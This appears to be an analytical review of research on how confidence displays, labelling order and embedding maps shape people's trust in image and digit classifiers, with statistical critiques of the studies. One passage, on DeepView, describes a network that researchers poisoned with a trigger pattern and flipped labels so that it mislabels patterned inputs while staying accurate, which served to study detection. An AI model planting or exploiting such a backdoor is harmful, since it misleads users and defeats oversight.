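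Checking answers didn't guarantee accuracy either. People who saw the single bar reported using web searches for just over half of the wrong answers and about 40% of the right ones, so they chose what to check fairly sensibly, but they were still no more accurate than the group without a bar. One participant in the study reported checking carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the questions right.

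The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The shading came from the probabilities of individual words, while the bar and the diagram used scores the model generated when prompted to estimate its own uncertainty. The diagram also reorganised the answer into arguments, which could have led people to check less even without the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident, so better estimates might have had different effects.

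The task also differs from image classification. A dog-breed classifier produces only a label, so there are no sentences to shade or arguments to arrange, and its user usually judges the photograph by eye instead of searching for facts. The single bar most resembles an ordinary confidence display. The other results are a warning that extra detail can increase agreement or reduce checking, but they don't show that an embedding map would have either effect.

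### Knowledge that the model lacks

Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores will improve the decisions people and a model make together only if people know things the model doesn't about the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, 80 with 90% confidence and 20 with 55% confidence, and both scores are calibrated. Ana and Ben each accept the 80 confident labels and judge the other 20 photographs themselves.

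| | Right on the 80 confident cases | Right on the 20 doubtful cases | Total alone | Total with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 72 | 11 | 83 | |
| Ana | 64 | 10 | 74 | 82 |
| Ben | 56 | 16 | 72 | 88 |

Ana and Ben follow the confidence scores in exactly the same way. Ana is more accurate on her own, but she finds the same photographs difficult as the classifier does, so the team does slightly worse than the classifier alone. Ben makes more mistakes on easy photographs but can recognise the breeds that the classifier confuses, so his team does better. The change in accuracy compared with using the classifier alone is

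d × (h − m)

where d is the share of doubtful cases, h is the person's accuracy on them, and m is the model's. For Ana this is 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.55), or −1 percentage point, and for Ben it is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.55), or 5 points. A better display can help people find the doubtful cases, but it won't raise h unless it also gives them something they can use to judge those cases. An embedding map might do this if it led Ana to similar photographs whose breeds she knew. A map that only marked the photograph as doubtful would leave her where the confidence score did.

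Ana could still help even if she were no more accurate than the classifier on the doubtful cases overall. She would need to recognise which of her own answers were reliable and use the classifier's answers for the rest. This depends on both her confidence and the classifier's being informative.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 cases that a system had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was right on only 46 of them (38%). Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the cases where its first choice was right, but by only 5 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

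Disagreement is also informative. Suppose there are two possible labels, the classifier is 80% confident, and a person who is right 70% of the time chooses the other label. If their errors are independent, the probability that the classifier is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The first product is the chance that the classifier is right and the person wrong, and the second is the chance of the reverse. The classifier is still more likely to be right, but its chance of being right is much lower than its stated confidence. At a confidence of 60%, the same calculation gives the classifier a 0.39 chance of being right, so the person should keep their own answer. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent, so it doesn't hold if a blurry photograph misleads both of them.

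A confidence score can therefore work well across all cases but poorly on those where people must choose between their own answer and the model's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found this in a study of teams of people and AI systems playing a question-answering game. When people and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to chance as a guide to whose answer to choose. The teams still did better than either people or AI alone. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time.

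## Do confidence displays seen while labelling change later trust in the classifier?

In the experiments described so far, people could see the classifier's confidence while they decided whether to keep its answer. A display can also leave a lasting impression. Someone who helps train a classifier may see dozens of its guesses, each with a chart of its confidence, and later use the finished classifier without any chart. Iuzzolino and colleagues tested whether the choice of chart affects how much people go along with the classifier afterwards. They compared all seven displays in the blurry Chihuahua example, ranging from the label alone to the t-SNE map, so theirs is one of the few experiments to compare an embedding map with simpler displays of confidence.

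### How active learning chooses what people see

Labelling thousands of photographs by hand is slow and expensive. Active learning reduces the work by using the classifier's own uncertainty to pick the photographs that people label. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on a small set of labelled photographs.
2. Calculate its confidence on the unlabelled ones.
3. Have a person label the photographs with the lowest confidence.
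4. Add those labels to the training set, retrain and repeat.

Low-confidence photographs come first because their labels are the hardest to predict. With two classes and calibrated confidence, a correct label resolves 1 bit of uncertainty (measured as predictive entropy) at 50% confidence, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, so one label at 50% resolves about as much uncertainty as twelve at 99%.

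Researchers call the rule that selects the photographs a query policy. Some labelling tools instead let people use an embedding map to choose what to label next. Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithm*, analysed ten strategies people use to pick points to label from a two-dimensional scatter plot. Some people chose dense regions or outliers, while others chose points near the border between two of the model's classes. In the dog-breed experiment the software made the selection, so people could look at the map but not choose photographs from it.

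Asking people to label the hardest photographs can make a classifier seem worse than it is. If it is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the photographs selected for labelling, the person labelling them will see it fail on four out of ten. Iuzzolino and colleagues suspected that this poor impression would persist once people began to use the classifier.

### A classifier made from other people's answers

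The researchers simulated the classifier using photographs of six dog breeds, arranged in three pairs that are easy to confuse. They coarsened each photograph to four different degrees, which gave 200 images per pair. About ten people from an online crowd then classified each image, and the share who were right became the classifier's confidence. If seven out of ten people recognised the breed, the confidence was 70%, and the simulated classifier gave the right label with a probability of 0.7.

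This method guarantees that the confidence is calibrated, at least on average. It also makes the classifier unsure about exactly the images that people find hard, which is often not true of real neural networks.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 630 people online and kept the data of 605. They excluded people who had reversed every label during training, or whose stated agreement with the classifier repeatedly failed to match what they had done. Each person saw one display and one query policy, and the experiment went as follows:

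1. **Tutorial.** People learned to tell "dog breed A" from "not dog breed A" and saw how to read their display. They moved on after labelling five images of each kind correctly.
2. **Training.** They saw 25 images, each with the classifier's label and the display, and kept or changed each label.
3. **Pause.** A progress bar ran for about ten seconds while the classifier supposedly learned from their answers. In fact nothing changed.
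4. **Test.** They saw 25 more images with labels but no display. They kept or changed each label and answered three questions about it on a seven-point scale.
5. **Questionnaire.** They rated the classifier as a whole.

The researchers left the display out of the test because they wanted to measure trust formed during labelling, and showing confidence again could have interfered with it.

The study used five query policies. One used only low-confidence images (below 79%), and another used only high-confidence images (79% or more). The other three drew on the full range of confidence and differed only in order, which was random, low to high, or high to low. Everyone was tested on a balanced mixture of images.

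| Images seen in training | Test labels changed | Trust during the test (out of 7) | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low confidence | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |
| All high confidence | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |
| Mixture, random order | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| Mixture, low to high | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 |
| Mixture, high to low | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 |

People who had trained on hard images changed twice as many labels in the test as people who had trained on easy ones. They also rated the classifier as more deceptive (3.38, compared with 2.88). One sentence in the paper's discussion instead associates the easy images with a sense of deception and lower trust. This is probably a slip, because the reported means and the paper's conclusion both point to the hard images.

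The people who trained on easy images still trusted the classifier the most, although they had some reason to become suspicious. They had seen it get nearly all the clear photographs right and then start making mistakes on blurry ones.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The low-confidence images were harder to recognise, the classifier mislabelled them more often, and most of the displays showed lower scores for them. The experiment varied all three together. But the scores can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw hard images with no display still changed 20% of the test labels. They must have been reacting to the images and to the mistakes they noticed.

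### What the display added

Averaged over the query policies, the choice of display had no detectable effect on how many labels people changed or how much they trusted the classifier. The effect of the query policy did seem to depend on the display, but Iuzzolino and colleagues concluded that the display mattered much less than the policy, and only in combination with it.

These are the shares of test labels that people changed, for four of the displays:

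| Display seen in training | After low-confidence images | After high-confidence images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 22% | 9% | 13 points |
| One bar | 25% | 13% | 12 points |
| Strip with density curve | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| t-SNE map | 23% | 8% | 15 points |

The t-SNE map has the largest difference of the four, but the figures are too imprecise to show that a map amplifies first impressions, making a classifier look worse after hard cases and better after easy ones. The paper gives each share a standard error of about 1.8 or 1.9 percentage points. The map's difference is 2 points larger than the percentage display's, and the standard error of that comparison is about 3.7 points.

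The paper's follow-up tests don't isolate the effect of the display either. The significant differences it lists are between people who trained on easy images and people who trained on hard ones. For example, people who saw the t-SNE map with easy images changed 8% of the labels, while people who saw one bar with hard images changed 25%. Most of that difference could come from the images, so a fair test of the map would keep them the same. Among people who trained on hard images, those who had seen the map changed 23% of the labels and those who had seen no display changed 20%, a gap within the range of chance.

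The groups were also small. Seven displays and five query policies make 35 combinations, with about 17 people in each.

### 605 people or 15,000 answers?

The interactions may not be real, because the analysis seems to have treated every answer as coming from a different person. The 605 participants each saw 25 test images, giving 15,125 answers. The error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating noise, were 14,180 for label changes and 15,040 for trust during the test. The statistical model adjusted for question number and experience with machine learning, but the paper mentions no term for the individual participant.

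The standard errors point the same way. Each combination had about 17.3 people and so about 432 answers. If those were 432 independent decisions, each with a 17% chance of a change, the standard error would be

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 432) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, which is what the paper reports.

But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Some people change labels readily and others hardly ever do. If a person gives m answers and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of a group's average is larger than the independent calculation implies by a factor of

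1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 answers and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.4. The paper's F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with that expected from noise, would shrink by about the same factor.

| Effect on label changes | F as reported | F with a correlation of 0.1 | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query policy | 27.6 | 8.1 | about 2.4 |
| Query policy combined with display | 2.8 | 0.8 | about 1.5 |

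The effect of the query policy is robust, but a correlation of just 0.04 would make its interaction with the display non-significant. The corresponding interaction for trust during the test was stronger (F = 6.2), but a correlation of about 0.13 would make it non-significant too. A correlation of that size is quite possible for ratings, since some people give high ratings more readily than others.

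The final questionnaire avoids this problem because it produced one score per person on each scale. Its analysis still found that the query policy affected trust and perceived deception, but found no interaction between the policy and the display. However, it lists 616 error degrees of freedom, more than the 605 people kept, so it may include some people who should have been excluded. Counting each answer as a separate person also makes small differences look significant, yet the analysis that did this still found no average effect of the display. This is fairly good evidence that none of the seven displays had a large average effect.

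*Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used an AI decision aid at work. It analysed their repeated answers with mixed models, which can give each driver their own baseline. Different ways of framing uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly, so there was no simple ranking of displays. However, drivers relied on the tool more when they thought its estimates were accurate.

### Do the first cases anchor trust?

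Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest that early cases may anchor people's trust, so a classifier that begins with confident answers would make a lasting good impression. They took this idea partly from research on how earlier scatter plots influence later judgements. As possible evidence, they note that people who saw images ordered from high to low confidence trusted the classifier more during the test than people who saw only low-confidence images (5.51 versus 5.23).

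That comparison can't separate the effect of the first images from the effect of the rest, because the high-to-low group began with confident answers and also saw many more of them in total. Comparing high-to-low with low-to-high is better, since both groups saw the same kind of mixture in opposite orders. They changed 17% and 18% of the labels, respectively. Their trust during the test was 5.51 and 5.62, the opposite of what anchoring predicts, and their trust afterwards was 4.55 and 4.46, a small gap in the predicted direction. The order of the images therefore made little difference, although the proportion of hard images had a large effect.

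Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found a similar result in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, which compared early mistakes with late ones. They had 153 people check a simulated system that drew boxes around human faces. Everyone saw 90 photographs in three rounds, and the system was wrong on 18 of them. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People noticed the direction of change, but their trust at the end did not differ detectably between the three patterns.

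Participants finished the face task in about 14 minutes and the dog task in five to ten, so neither experiment shows what happens when someone forms an impression one day and uses the classifier weeks later. A bad start could also have a different effect if people can stop using the system, because they might never see it improve.

### What a changed label measures

Iuzzolino and colleagues treat label changes as an objective measure of trust, reasoning that people who often overrule a classifier, especially when they feel sure of themselves, are less willing to rely on it. But a changed label may be a mistake or a good correction. The researchers did not report how many of the changed labels had been wrong, so their measure shows how often people agreed with the classifier but not whether they relied on it correctly.

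The omission matters because many of the test labels were wrong. The simulated classifier was as accurate as the crowd, which averaged 82%, 71% and 81% on the three pairs of breeds, so on average about 22 in every 100 test labels should have been wrong. People who trained on easy images changed only 11 in 100, so they must have kept at least half of the wrong labels, which is substantial over-reliance by the usual outcome-based definition. People who trained on hard images changed 22 in 100, which matches the expected number of errors, but they could have corrected all of the wrong labels or none of them.

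It is also not clear that people should have changed more labels. Suppose 70% of people recognise an image, so the classifier and a typical participant each have a 70% chance of labelling it correctly. If their errors are independent, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that only the classifier is right and the same chance that only the person is right, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The same holds for any other percentage, because the researchers built the classifier to be exactly as accurate as people on each image. A person who changes the label at every disagreement will therefore be as accurate, on average, as a person who never changes one.

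Here is what that would mean for 100 test labels if half of all changes corrected an error:

| | Trained on hard images | Trained on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 22 | 11 |
| Errors corrected | 11 | 5.5 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 11 | 5.5 |
| Errors kept | 11 | 16.5 |
| Correct labels at the end | 78 | 78 |

In this calculation, people who trained on easy images keep more of the classifier's errors but wrongly change fewer of its correct labels, and both groups end up with the same accuracy. People in the experiment may have done better than the calculation suggests, because someone who can tell a clear Chihuahua from a doubtful one can choose to overrule the classifier only when they are sure. The researchers asked people how confident they were in each decision, so their data could be used to check whether confident changes were usually right.

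The study measured trust during the test by averaging three ratings: agreement with the classifier's label, confidence in that label, and confidence in one's own decision to keep or change it. The first rating largely repeats whether the person kept or changed the label. The third measures self-confidence, so a person who is certain that the classifier is wrong gets a higher trust score than someone who thinks the label is just as poor but is less sure about overruling it. The paper reports modest internal consistency for this scale, with a Cronbach's alpha only slightly above 0.65 (it would be 1 if all the items moved together). The final questionnaire is a better guide to people's attitudes, though its scales were no more consistent.

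People can also change labels out of habit. In the low-confidence training set, every image had a more than one in five chance of being mislabelled, so people who checked carefully had to make many corrections. They may have kept correcting labels at a similar rate in the test, even if they had no particular opinion of the classifier.

The label still seems to have influenced people in every group. A participant who ignored the classifier and judged the images as well as the crowd had would disagree with the label whenever exactly one of the two was right, which would be about 30% of the time across easy and hard images. Even the most sceptical group changed only 22% of the labels. Either people deferred to the label on some images where they would have chosen differently, or they were better at the task than the crowd.

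### Did the t-SNE map cause over-trust?

The experiment found little sign that the map made people over-trust the classifier. People who saw the map while labelling hard images later changed slightly more labels than people who saw no display (23% against 20%). They should have changed fewer if the map's sophistication had made a weak classifier look competent. Their trust ratings during the test were also among the lower ones, and were significantly below those of people who had trained on easy images with any display.

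After easy images, people who had seen the map changed only 8% of the labels. About 22% of the labels were wrong, so they must have left nearly two-thirds of the errors or more uncorrected. But people who had seen a plain percentage changed 9%, so the map can't have contributed much. The easy images probably gave both groups too good an impression of the classifier.

The map was also a poor example of an embedding map, because its positions were not tied to the simulated classifier. The researchers extracted the features for t-SNE with TensorFlow, a neural network library, but took the classifier's labels and confidence from the crowd. The positions therefore showed which images some network represented similarly. Everyone in the crowd might have recognised a photograph that sat between two clusters, so even a participant who understood t-SNE perfectly could not have relied on the map to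 find doubtful labels. The experiment is better evidence about whether a technical-looking picture impresses people than about whether a real map of a classifier's features helps them understand the classifier.

The researchers didn't test whether people understood the displays. People had to recognise the dogs to pass the tutorial, but they could do that from the example photographs without looking at the display. They also had little time to study it, since the whole session, including 50 images and a questionnaire, took about ten minutes at most. So the lack of a clear effect could mean that people understood the map and found it unhelpful, or that they ignored it.

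Two other features of the design limit what the study can show about over-trust. People made their test decisions without a display, so the results don't show whether a map would have led them to accept a wrong label. The classifier's confidence was also calibrated, so people seldom saw a very confident mistake. A real classifier can be confidently wrong about photographs that anyone would recognise, such as the cats that ended up in the dog cluster, and a display is most likely to mislead people in such cases.

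### Later experiments on labelling and trust

*Assessing User Trust in Active Learning Systems* (Thomas, Oh and Szafir, 2024) is the closest follow-up and examines the same two factors, query policy and uncertainty display. Szafir was also one of the four researchers who worked on the dog-breed experiment.

Correcting a classifier may itself lower trust in it. In the 2020 experiment with faces, half of the participants only said whether the system was right. The others also fixed its mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. They trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when its accuracy rose. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have put effort into correcting them. The same could be true of the dog photographs, because people who trained on hard images had more errors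 to correct.

The people who fixed mistakes in that experiment were also the only ones who believed the system was learning, so either factor could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two factors by reusing data from two of the earlier groups and adding two new groups, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference to trust. This makes it less likely that the dog-breed experiment's results were affected by the false story everyone heard about the classifier learning from their answers.

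Fixing mistakes had a weaker effect this time. People who fixed them were more likely to say that the system had got worse, but neither their trust in it nor their estimates of its accuracy were significantly lower. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that trust fell.

The 2026 paper also cites Iuzzolino and colleagues as evidence that people come to distrust a system when they have to correct its objective errors. The dog-breed experiment shows that people trust a classifier less after correcting hard cases than after correcting easy ones. It can't show that correcting errors itself lowers trust, because it had no comparison group that used the classifier without correcting labels.

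Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments with text, with 144 and 94 people. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect on trust or estimates of accuracy.

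People in the face task also came to think the system was less accurate over the three rounds, while people in both text tasks came to think it was more accurate, although its accuracy was 80% throughout. The researchers suggest that a missed face is an obvious mistake, whereas people can disagree about which words matter and may gradually come to accept the classifier's choices. They did not directly vary how obvious the mistakes were, and the text tasks also differed from the face task in showing reasons for each label. If they are right, people who label photographs for a dog-breed classifier may come to think less of it the longer they work, because a wrong breed is also an obvious mistake.

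## Do maps and example layouts help people tell a reliable model from an unreliable one?

The t-SNE map in the dog-breed experiment wasn't based on the classifier that people were judging. A fairer test would use a map based on the classifier's own predictions. Researchers have built such maps, and one team asked people to use them to compare two models. Other teams showed people labelled examples without a map, to help them decide whether to accept a single prediction. A display that helps people choose a model may not help them check a prediction, or vice versa.

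### A map built from the classifier's predictions

If every input had only two features, a designer could run the classifier at every position on a scatter plot and colour the background by the predicted class. Images have thousands of features, so most positions on a flat map don't correspond to any particular image. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, get around this in four steps:

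1. Place the images on a plane with a version of UMAP that takes the classifier's predictions into account.
2. Lay a fine grid over the plane and construct an artificial image for each grid position.
3. Run the classifier on the artificial images.
4. Colour the background by predicted class, with stronger colour where the classifier is more certain.

Ordinary UMAP, applied to raw images, would go by the similarity of their pixels. DeepView's distance also counts how much the classifier's prediction changes on the way from one image to the other:

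d(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ [(1 − λ) D(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖]

The points pᵢ are evenly spaced blends from image x to image y, and f(pᵢ) is the set of class probabilities the classifier gives to each blend. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. λ controls how much the pixels count, and Schulz and colleagues fixed it at 0.65.

Suppose a classifier gives two photographs the same probabilities, 90% Chihuahua and 10% miniature pinscher, but reverses them for the blend halfway between. Comparing only the two photographs would give a D of zero. Following the path through the blend gives 0.607 for each half, or 1.21 in total, so DeepView can keep the photographs apart even though they have the same label.

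Schulz and colleagues tested a map of 300 CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that was about 92% accurate. When they guessed each photograph's label from its five nearest neighbours on the map, they matched the network's label 96.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% on a UMAP plot based on pixels alone. This shows that the map follows the network's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct.

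The background is less dependable than the points. The researchers compared the network's label for each photograph with its label for the artificial image at the same position. The labels matched for 99.5% of the photographs used to build the background, but for only 83.3% of those held back. This means the background at a new photograph's position shows a different class from the one the network predicts about one time in six. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. These checks covered only the predicted class, and didn't test whether the strength of the colour matched the network's certainty, which matters most to someone looking for doubtful predictions.

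DeepView can reveal problems that an accuracy figure doesn't show. The researchers trained another network on clothing pictures after adding a small pattern to some of them and changing their labels, which taught the network to mislabel anything with that pattern. The network was still 90% accurate on ordinary pictures. On the map, some bags appeared next to the trousers, and artificial images from that area had the pattern in one corner. But the researchers knew what they had planted and didn't test whether anyone else would notice it. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024), which applies DeepView to text models, adds visual cues to help people judge parts of the plot.

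### Counting altered inputs as uncertain

Newen and Müller, in *Unsupervised DeepView*, adapted the method for data without labels. Their map marks points as certain or uncertain instead of showing classes. It also uses a broader meaning of "uncertain" that covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model:

U(x) = p_adv(x) + p_model(x)

The first term is the likelihood that input x is an adversarial example. The second is the likelihood that x is out-of-distribution for the model, which the software estimates from the model's certainty.

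Models often give confident predictions for adversarial examples, so their certainty alone won't reveal the problem. Newen and Müller therefore use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly an input's neighbours accumulate with distance:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours considered (20 in their software). With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the LID is 1.4; at distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 7.1. Earlier research found that adversarial examples tend to have high LIDs. The software runs UMAP on the data together with the LIDs and the model's certainties, then flags outliers as uncertain. Dark areas of the background indicate certainty and pale areas indicate uncertainty.

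A viewer can't tell from the map which term made a point uncertain. The software might flag a clearly written 7 because its surroundings resemble those of an altered image, even though the model is confident and correct. The sum also isn't a true probability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes this work, Newen (2025) notes that the adversarial score reflects the likelihood of an attack but isn't strictly a probability.

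Nearly all the points the software flagged were misclassified or adversarial (98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on Fashion-MNIST). However, Newen and Müller acknowledge that it misses some uncertain points and don't report how many. If a model made 100 mistakes and the software flagged ten of them and nothing else, every flag would be correct, but the map would make the model look far more reliable than it is.

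### An experiment with two digit classifiers

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested the Unsupervised DeepView map in a study of 196 people. They asked participants to imagine running a company and choosing software to recognise handwritten digits. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures, and the other 100 participants also saw maps.

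All participants first compared two models using only their accuracy figures. The first model scored 99% on one set of data and 80% on another, while the second scored 95% and 90%. The researchers considered the second model better, because a drop from a very high first score to a much lower second one can mean that a model has memorised its data. The paper calls the first score test accuracy in some places and training accuracy in others, but the reasoning fits training accuracy. Participants rated each model's trustworthiness, reliability, competence, accuracy and understandability from 1 to 6, with lower numbers meaning more trust.

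The 100 people in the map group then compared two more models with the same stated accuracy. For each model, they saw a map of the whole dataset and several example digits that the model had marked as certain or uncertain. One model's map had far more uncertain points than the other's. The researchers had trained that model without regularisation, a technique that usually helps a model cope with new data. In the examples, one model was uncertain about badly written digits and certain about clear ones, while the other showed the opposite pattern.

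| What people compared | Preferred model's rating | Other model's rating | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures (196 people) | 2.37 | 2.95 | 0.70 |
| Maps and examples (100 people) | 2.91 | 3.51 | 0.52 |

In the comparison of maps, people gave higher trust ratings to the model with few uncertain points. Cohen's d was 0.52, which is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 70% of people trusted this model more. The other model's average rating was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale (3.5), so people were closer to neutral about it than distrustful.

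The researchers also expected people to find the map more satisfying and more trustworthy than plain accuracy figures, but neither satisfaction with the explanation (p = .248) nor trust in it differed detectably between the two groups. On a separate set of questions about mistrust, the averages were 4.05 for the map and 4.31 for the figures. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant and conclude that people mistrusted the map more, but its p-value was .070, above the .05 threshold they had set. These questionnaire items were about the explanation (for example, "This explanation is misleading"), so the answers don't show how much people trusted the models.

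The background shading seemed to be the most confusing part. About 12% of the people who saw the map said they liked the visualizations, but 5% said the background colour caused considerable confusion. In the instructions, dark blue meant certain, light blue meant uncertain and white meant no data, so people had to tell light blue from white to know whether an area was uncertain or had no data. In Newen and Müller's original version, the whiter areas were the uncertain ones. Newen and colleagues recommend using fewer, more distinct colours.

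### Is a model with fewer doubts more reliable?

Newen and colleagues concluded that the map supports trust calibration because people trusted the better model more. But the models differed both in how much uncertainty they showed and in how sensible their examples were. Newen and colleagues imply, but don't state, that the preferred model was also the one with the sensible examples. If so, the experiment can't show which difference mattered. If the other model had the sensible examples, the result would be worse for the map, because people would have preferred a model that was uncertain about the wrong digits.

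Of the 85 people who said what they had based their decision on, 36 had gone by the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 had checked whether the labels on the examples made sense. Newen and colleagues describe the split as roughly even and recommend showing both kinds of information. But checking the examples is the better strategy, because it gives some idea of whether the model's uncertainty is justified, while counting uncertain points only shows how often the model is uncertain. The instructions may have encouraged people to count, because they explained that a darker picture meant a more certain model overall.

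The paper describes people as trusting the "objectively more certain model", but a more certain model isn't necessarily more accurate. Newen's dissertation similarly calls it a misconception that uncertainty always indicates a bad model. Some outcomes, such as the roll of a die, are unpredictable, and a good model of them should be uncertain. A good digit classifier should likewise be uncertain about a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7.

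A model that hides its doubts could therefore look better on the map while being less useful. Here are two imaginary models that each label 100 digits, 90 of them correctly:

| | Model with many doubts | Model with few doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90 | 90 |
| Digits marked uncertain | 15 | 3 |
| Errors among those digits | 8 | 1 |
| Errors marked certain | 2 | 9 |
| Correct labels after a person fixes the uncertain ones | 98 | 91 |

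The model with many uncertain predictions is much more helpful than the model with few, because a person can use those predictions to find most of its mistakes. Someone who judged the models by their amount of uncertainty would choose the less helpful one.

A developer can easily make a classifier look more certain without improving it. Doubling all the raw scores for the blurry Chihuahua would raise the confidence from 66% to 86% without changing the label. If the developer did this for every image, the classifier's accuracy would stay the same, but a DeepView background would show stronger colours. A seller would have a good reason to do this in Newen and colleagues' scenario, where several companies offer competing software.

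Buyers might not notice, just as most people who used the overconfident AI in the city-photograph experiment didn't notice at first. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) also found that its method of calibrating a model's confidence did not affect how much people said they trusted the model.

A clearer experiment would use four maps, combining few or many uncertain points with sensible or senseless examples. People who read the maps well should prefer those with sensible examples, however many uncertain points there are, while people who simply prefer fewer uncertain points should favour those maps even when the examples make no sense. A group that saw only the examples would also help. The 96 people who saw no map never rated the second pair of models, so the study doesn't show what the map added.

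Preferring the better model is weak evidence of calibrated trust, because someone could trust both models far too much and still rate the better one higher. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* used a stricter test. Participants judged an AI's classifications of 15 skin lesions, and the researchers compared those judgements with the AI's actual performance on the same cases. Participants could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they had no incentive to overstate or understate their trust.

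### Judging a model by its mistakes

People can also compare models by looking at a sample of their predictions. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, studied this with three networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. They showed the predictions in three ways:

- the most likely class alone
- the three most likely classes in order
- the three most likely classes with a bar for the probability of each.

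Participants saw ten predictions for each combination of network and display, and classified the photographs themselves. The researchers then interviewed 15 of them (ten students who had taken a course in machine learning or data science, and five machine learning engineers). All 15 found the bars the most helpful for judging a network's accuracy, and ten of the 15 found the single label the least helpful. The paper doesn't report whether the bars helped anyone rank the networks more accurately.

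Ten predictions are also a small sample. If each network's photographs were drawn separately at random, the 65% network would get at least as many right as the 83% one about a quarter of the time. One interviewee noticed this problem. He regarded what he saw as a snapshot and still had doubts about the networks' overall accuracy.

Many interviewees judged the networks by reading the probabilities or counting the errors, and they didn't treat all errors equally. Mistaking a cat for a dog seemed less serious to them than mistaking it for an airplane. Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could use this to signal how accurate a network is, since plausible errors might increase trust and implausible ones might reduce it.

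That would calibrate trust only if the errors of accurate networks were more plausible than those of inaccurate ones. Two networks can be wrong equally often while one confuses cats with dogs and the other confuses cats with airplanes. The first would seem more trustworthy, but its errors would be harder to catch. A plausible mistake, such as confusing two similar skin lesions, could also do far more harm than an absurd one that everyone notices.

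Heuer and Breiter's study is direct evidence only about labels and bars, because it didn't test a map. An embedding map could encourage the same judgement, because a mislabelled cat at the edge of the dog cluster looks like an understandable mistake.

### Leaves in grids, trees and graphs

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested whether labelled examples help people decide which of a classifier's predictions to accept. Their 33 participants worked at a US research laboratory, and about half had experience with data analysis or machine learning. In each trial, participants saw a leaf and the species that a classifier recommended, then decided whether to follow the recommendation. Afterwards, they learned whether the classifier had been right.

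The researchers chose examples by linking each leaf in the training data to its most similar leaves. Starting from the new leaf, they followed the shortest paths outwards until they reached a leaf of a different species. Participants therefore saw similar leaves of the recommended species and the closest leaves of other species. They saw them in one of three layouts:

- **Grid:** one column per species, with the most similar leaves at the top.
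- **Tree:** the new leaf at the top, with branches that lead to other species at the bottom.
- **Graph:** a network of linked leaves, usually with the new leaf near the centre.

The leaves appeared either as photographs or as rose charts, which are circular charts with a petal for each of the 14 features the classifier used. Each participant tried every layout with both photographs and charts, and also completed rounds with no examples. This took about three hours over two days.

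Yang and colleagues use "appropriate trust" for following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, so they were measuring what other researchers call reliance. These are some of the effect sizes they report:

| Comparison | Good decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples against no examples | 0.84 | −1.01 | −0.41 with photographs, unclear with charts |
| Photographs against charts | 1.90 | −1.63 | −1.13 |

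Examples helped people make better decisions, and photographs helped much more than charts. The classifier was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each round, so following every recommendation would have produced good decisions 74% of the time. With photographs as examples, people made nearly perfect decisions. To do this, they had to recognise the classifier's mistakes, not just agree with it more often, as people could in the used-car experiment.

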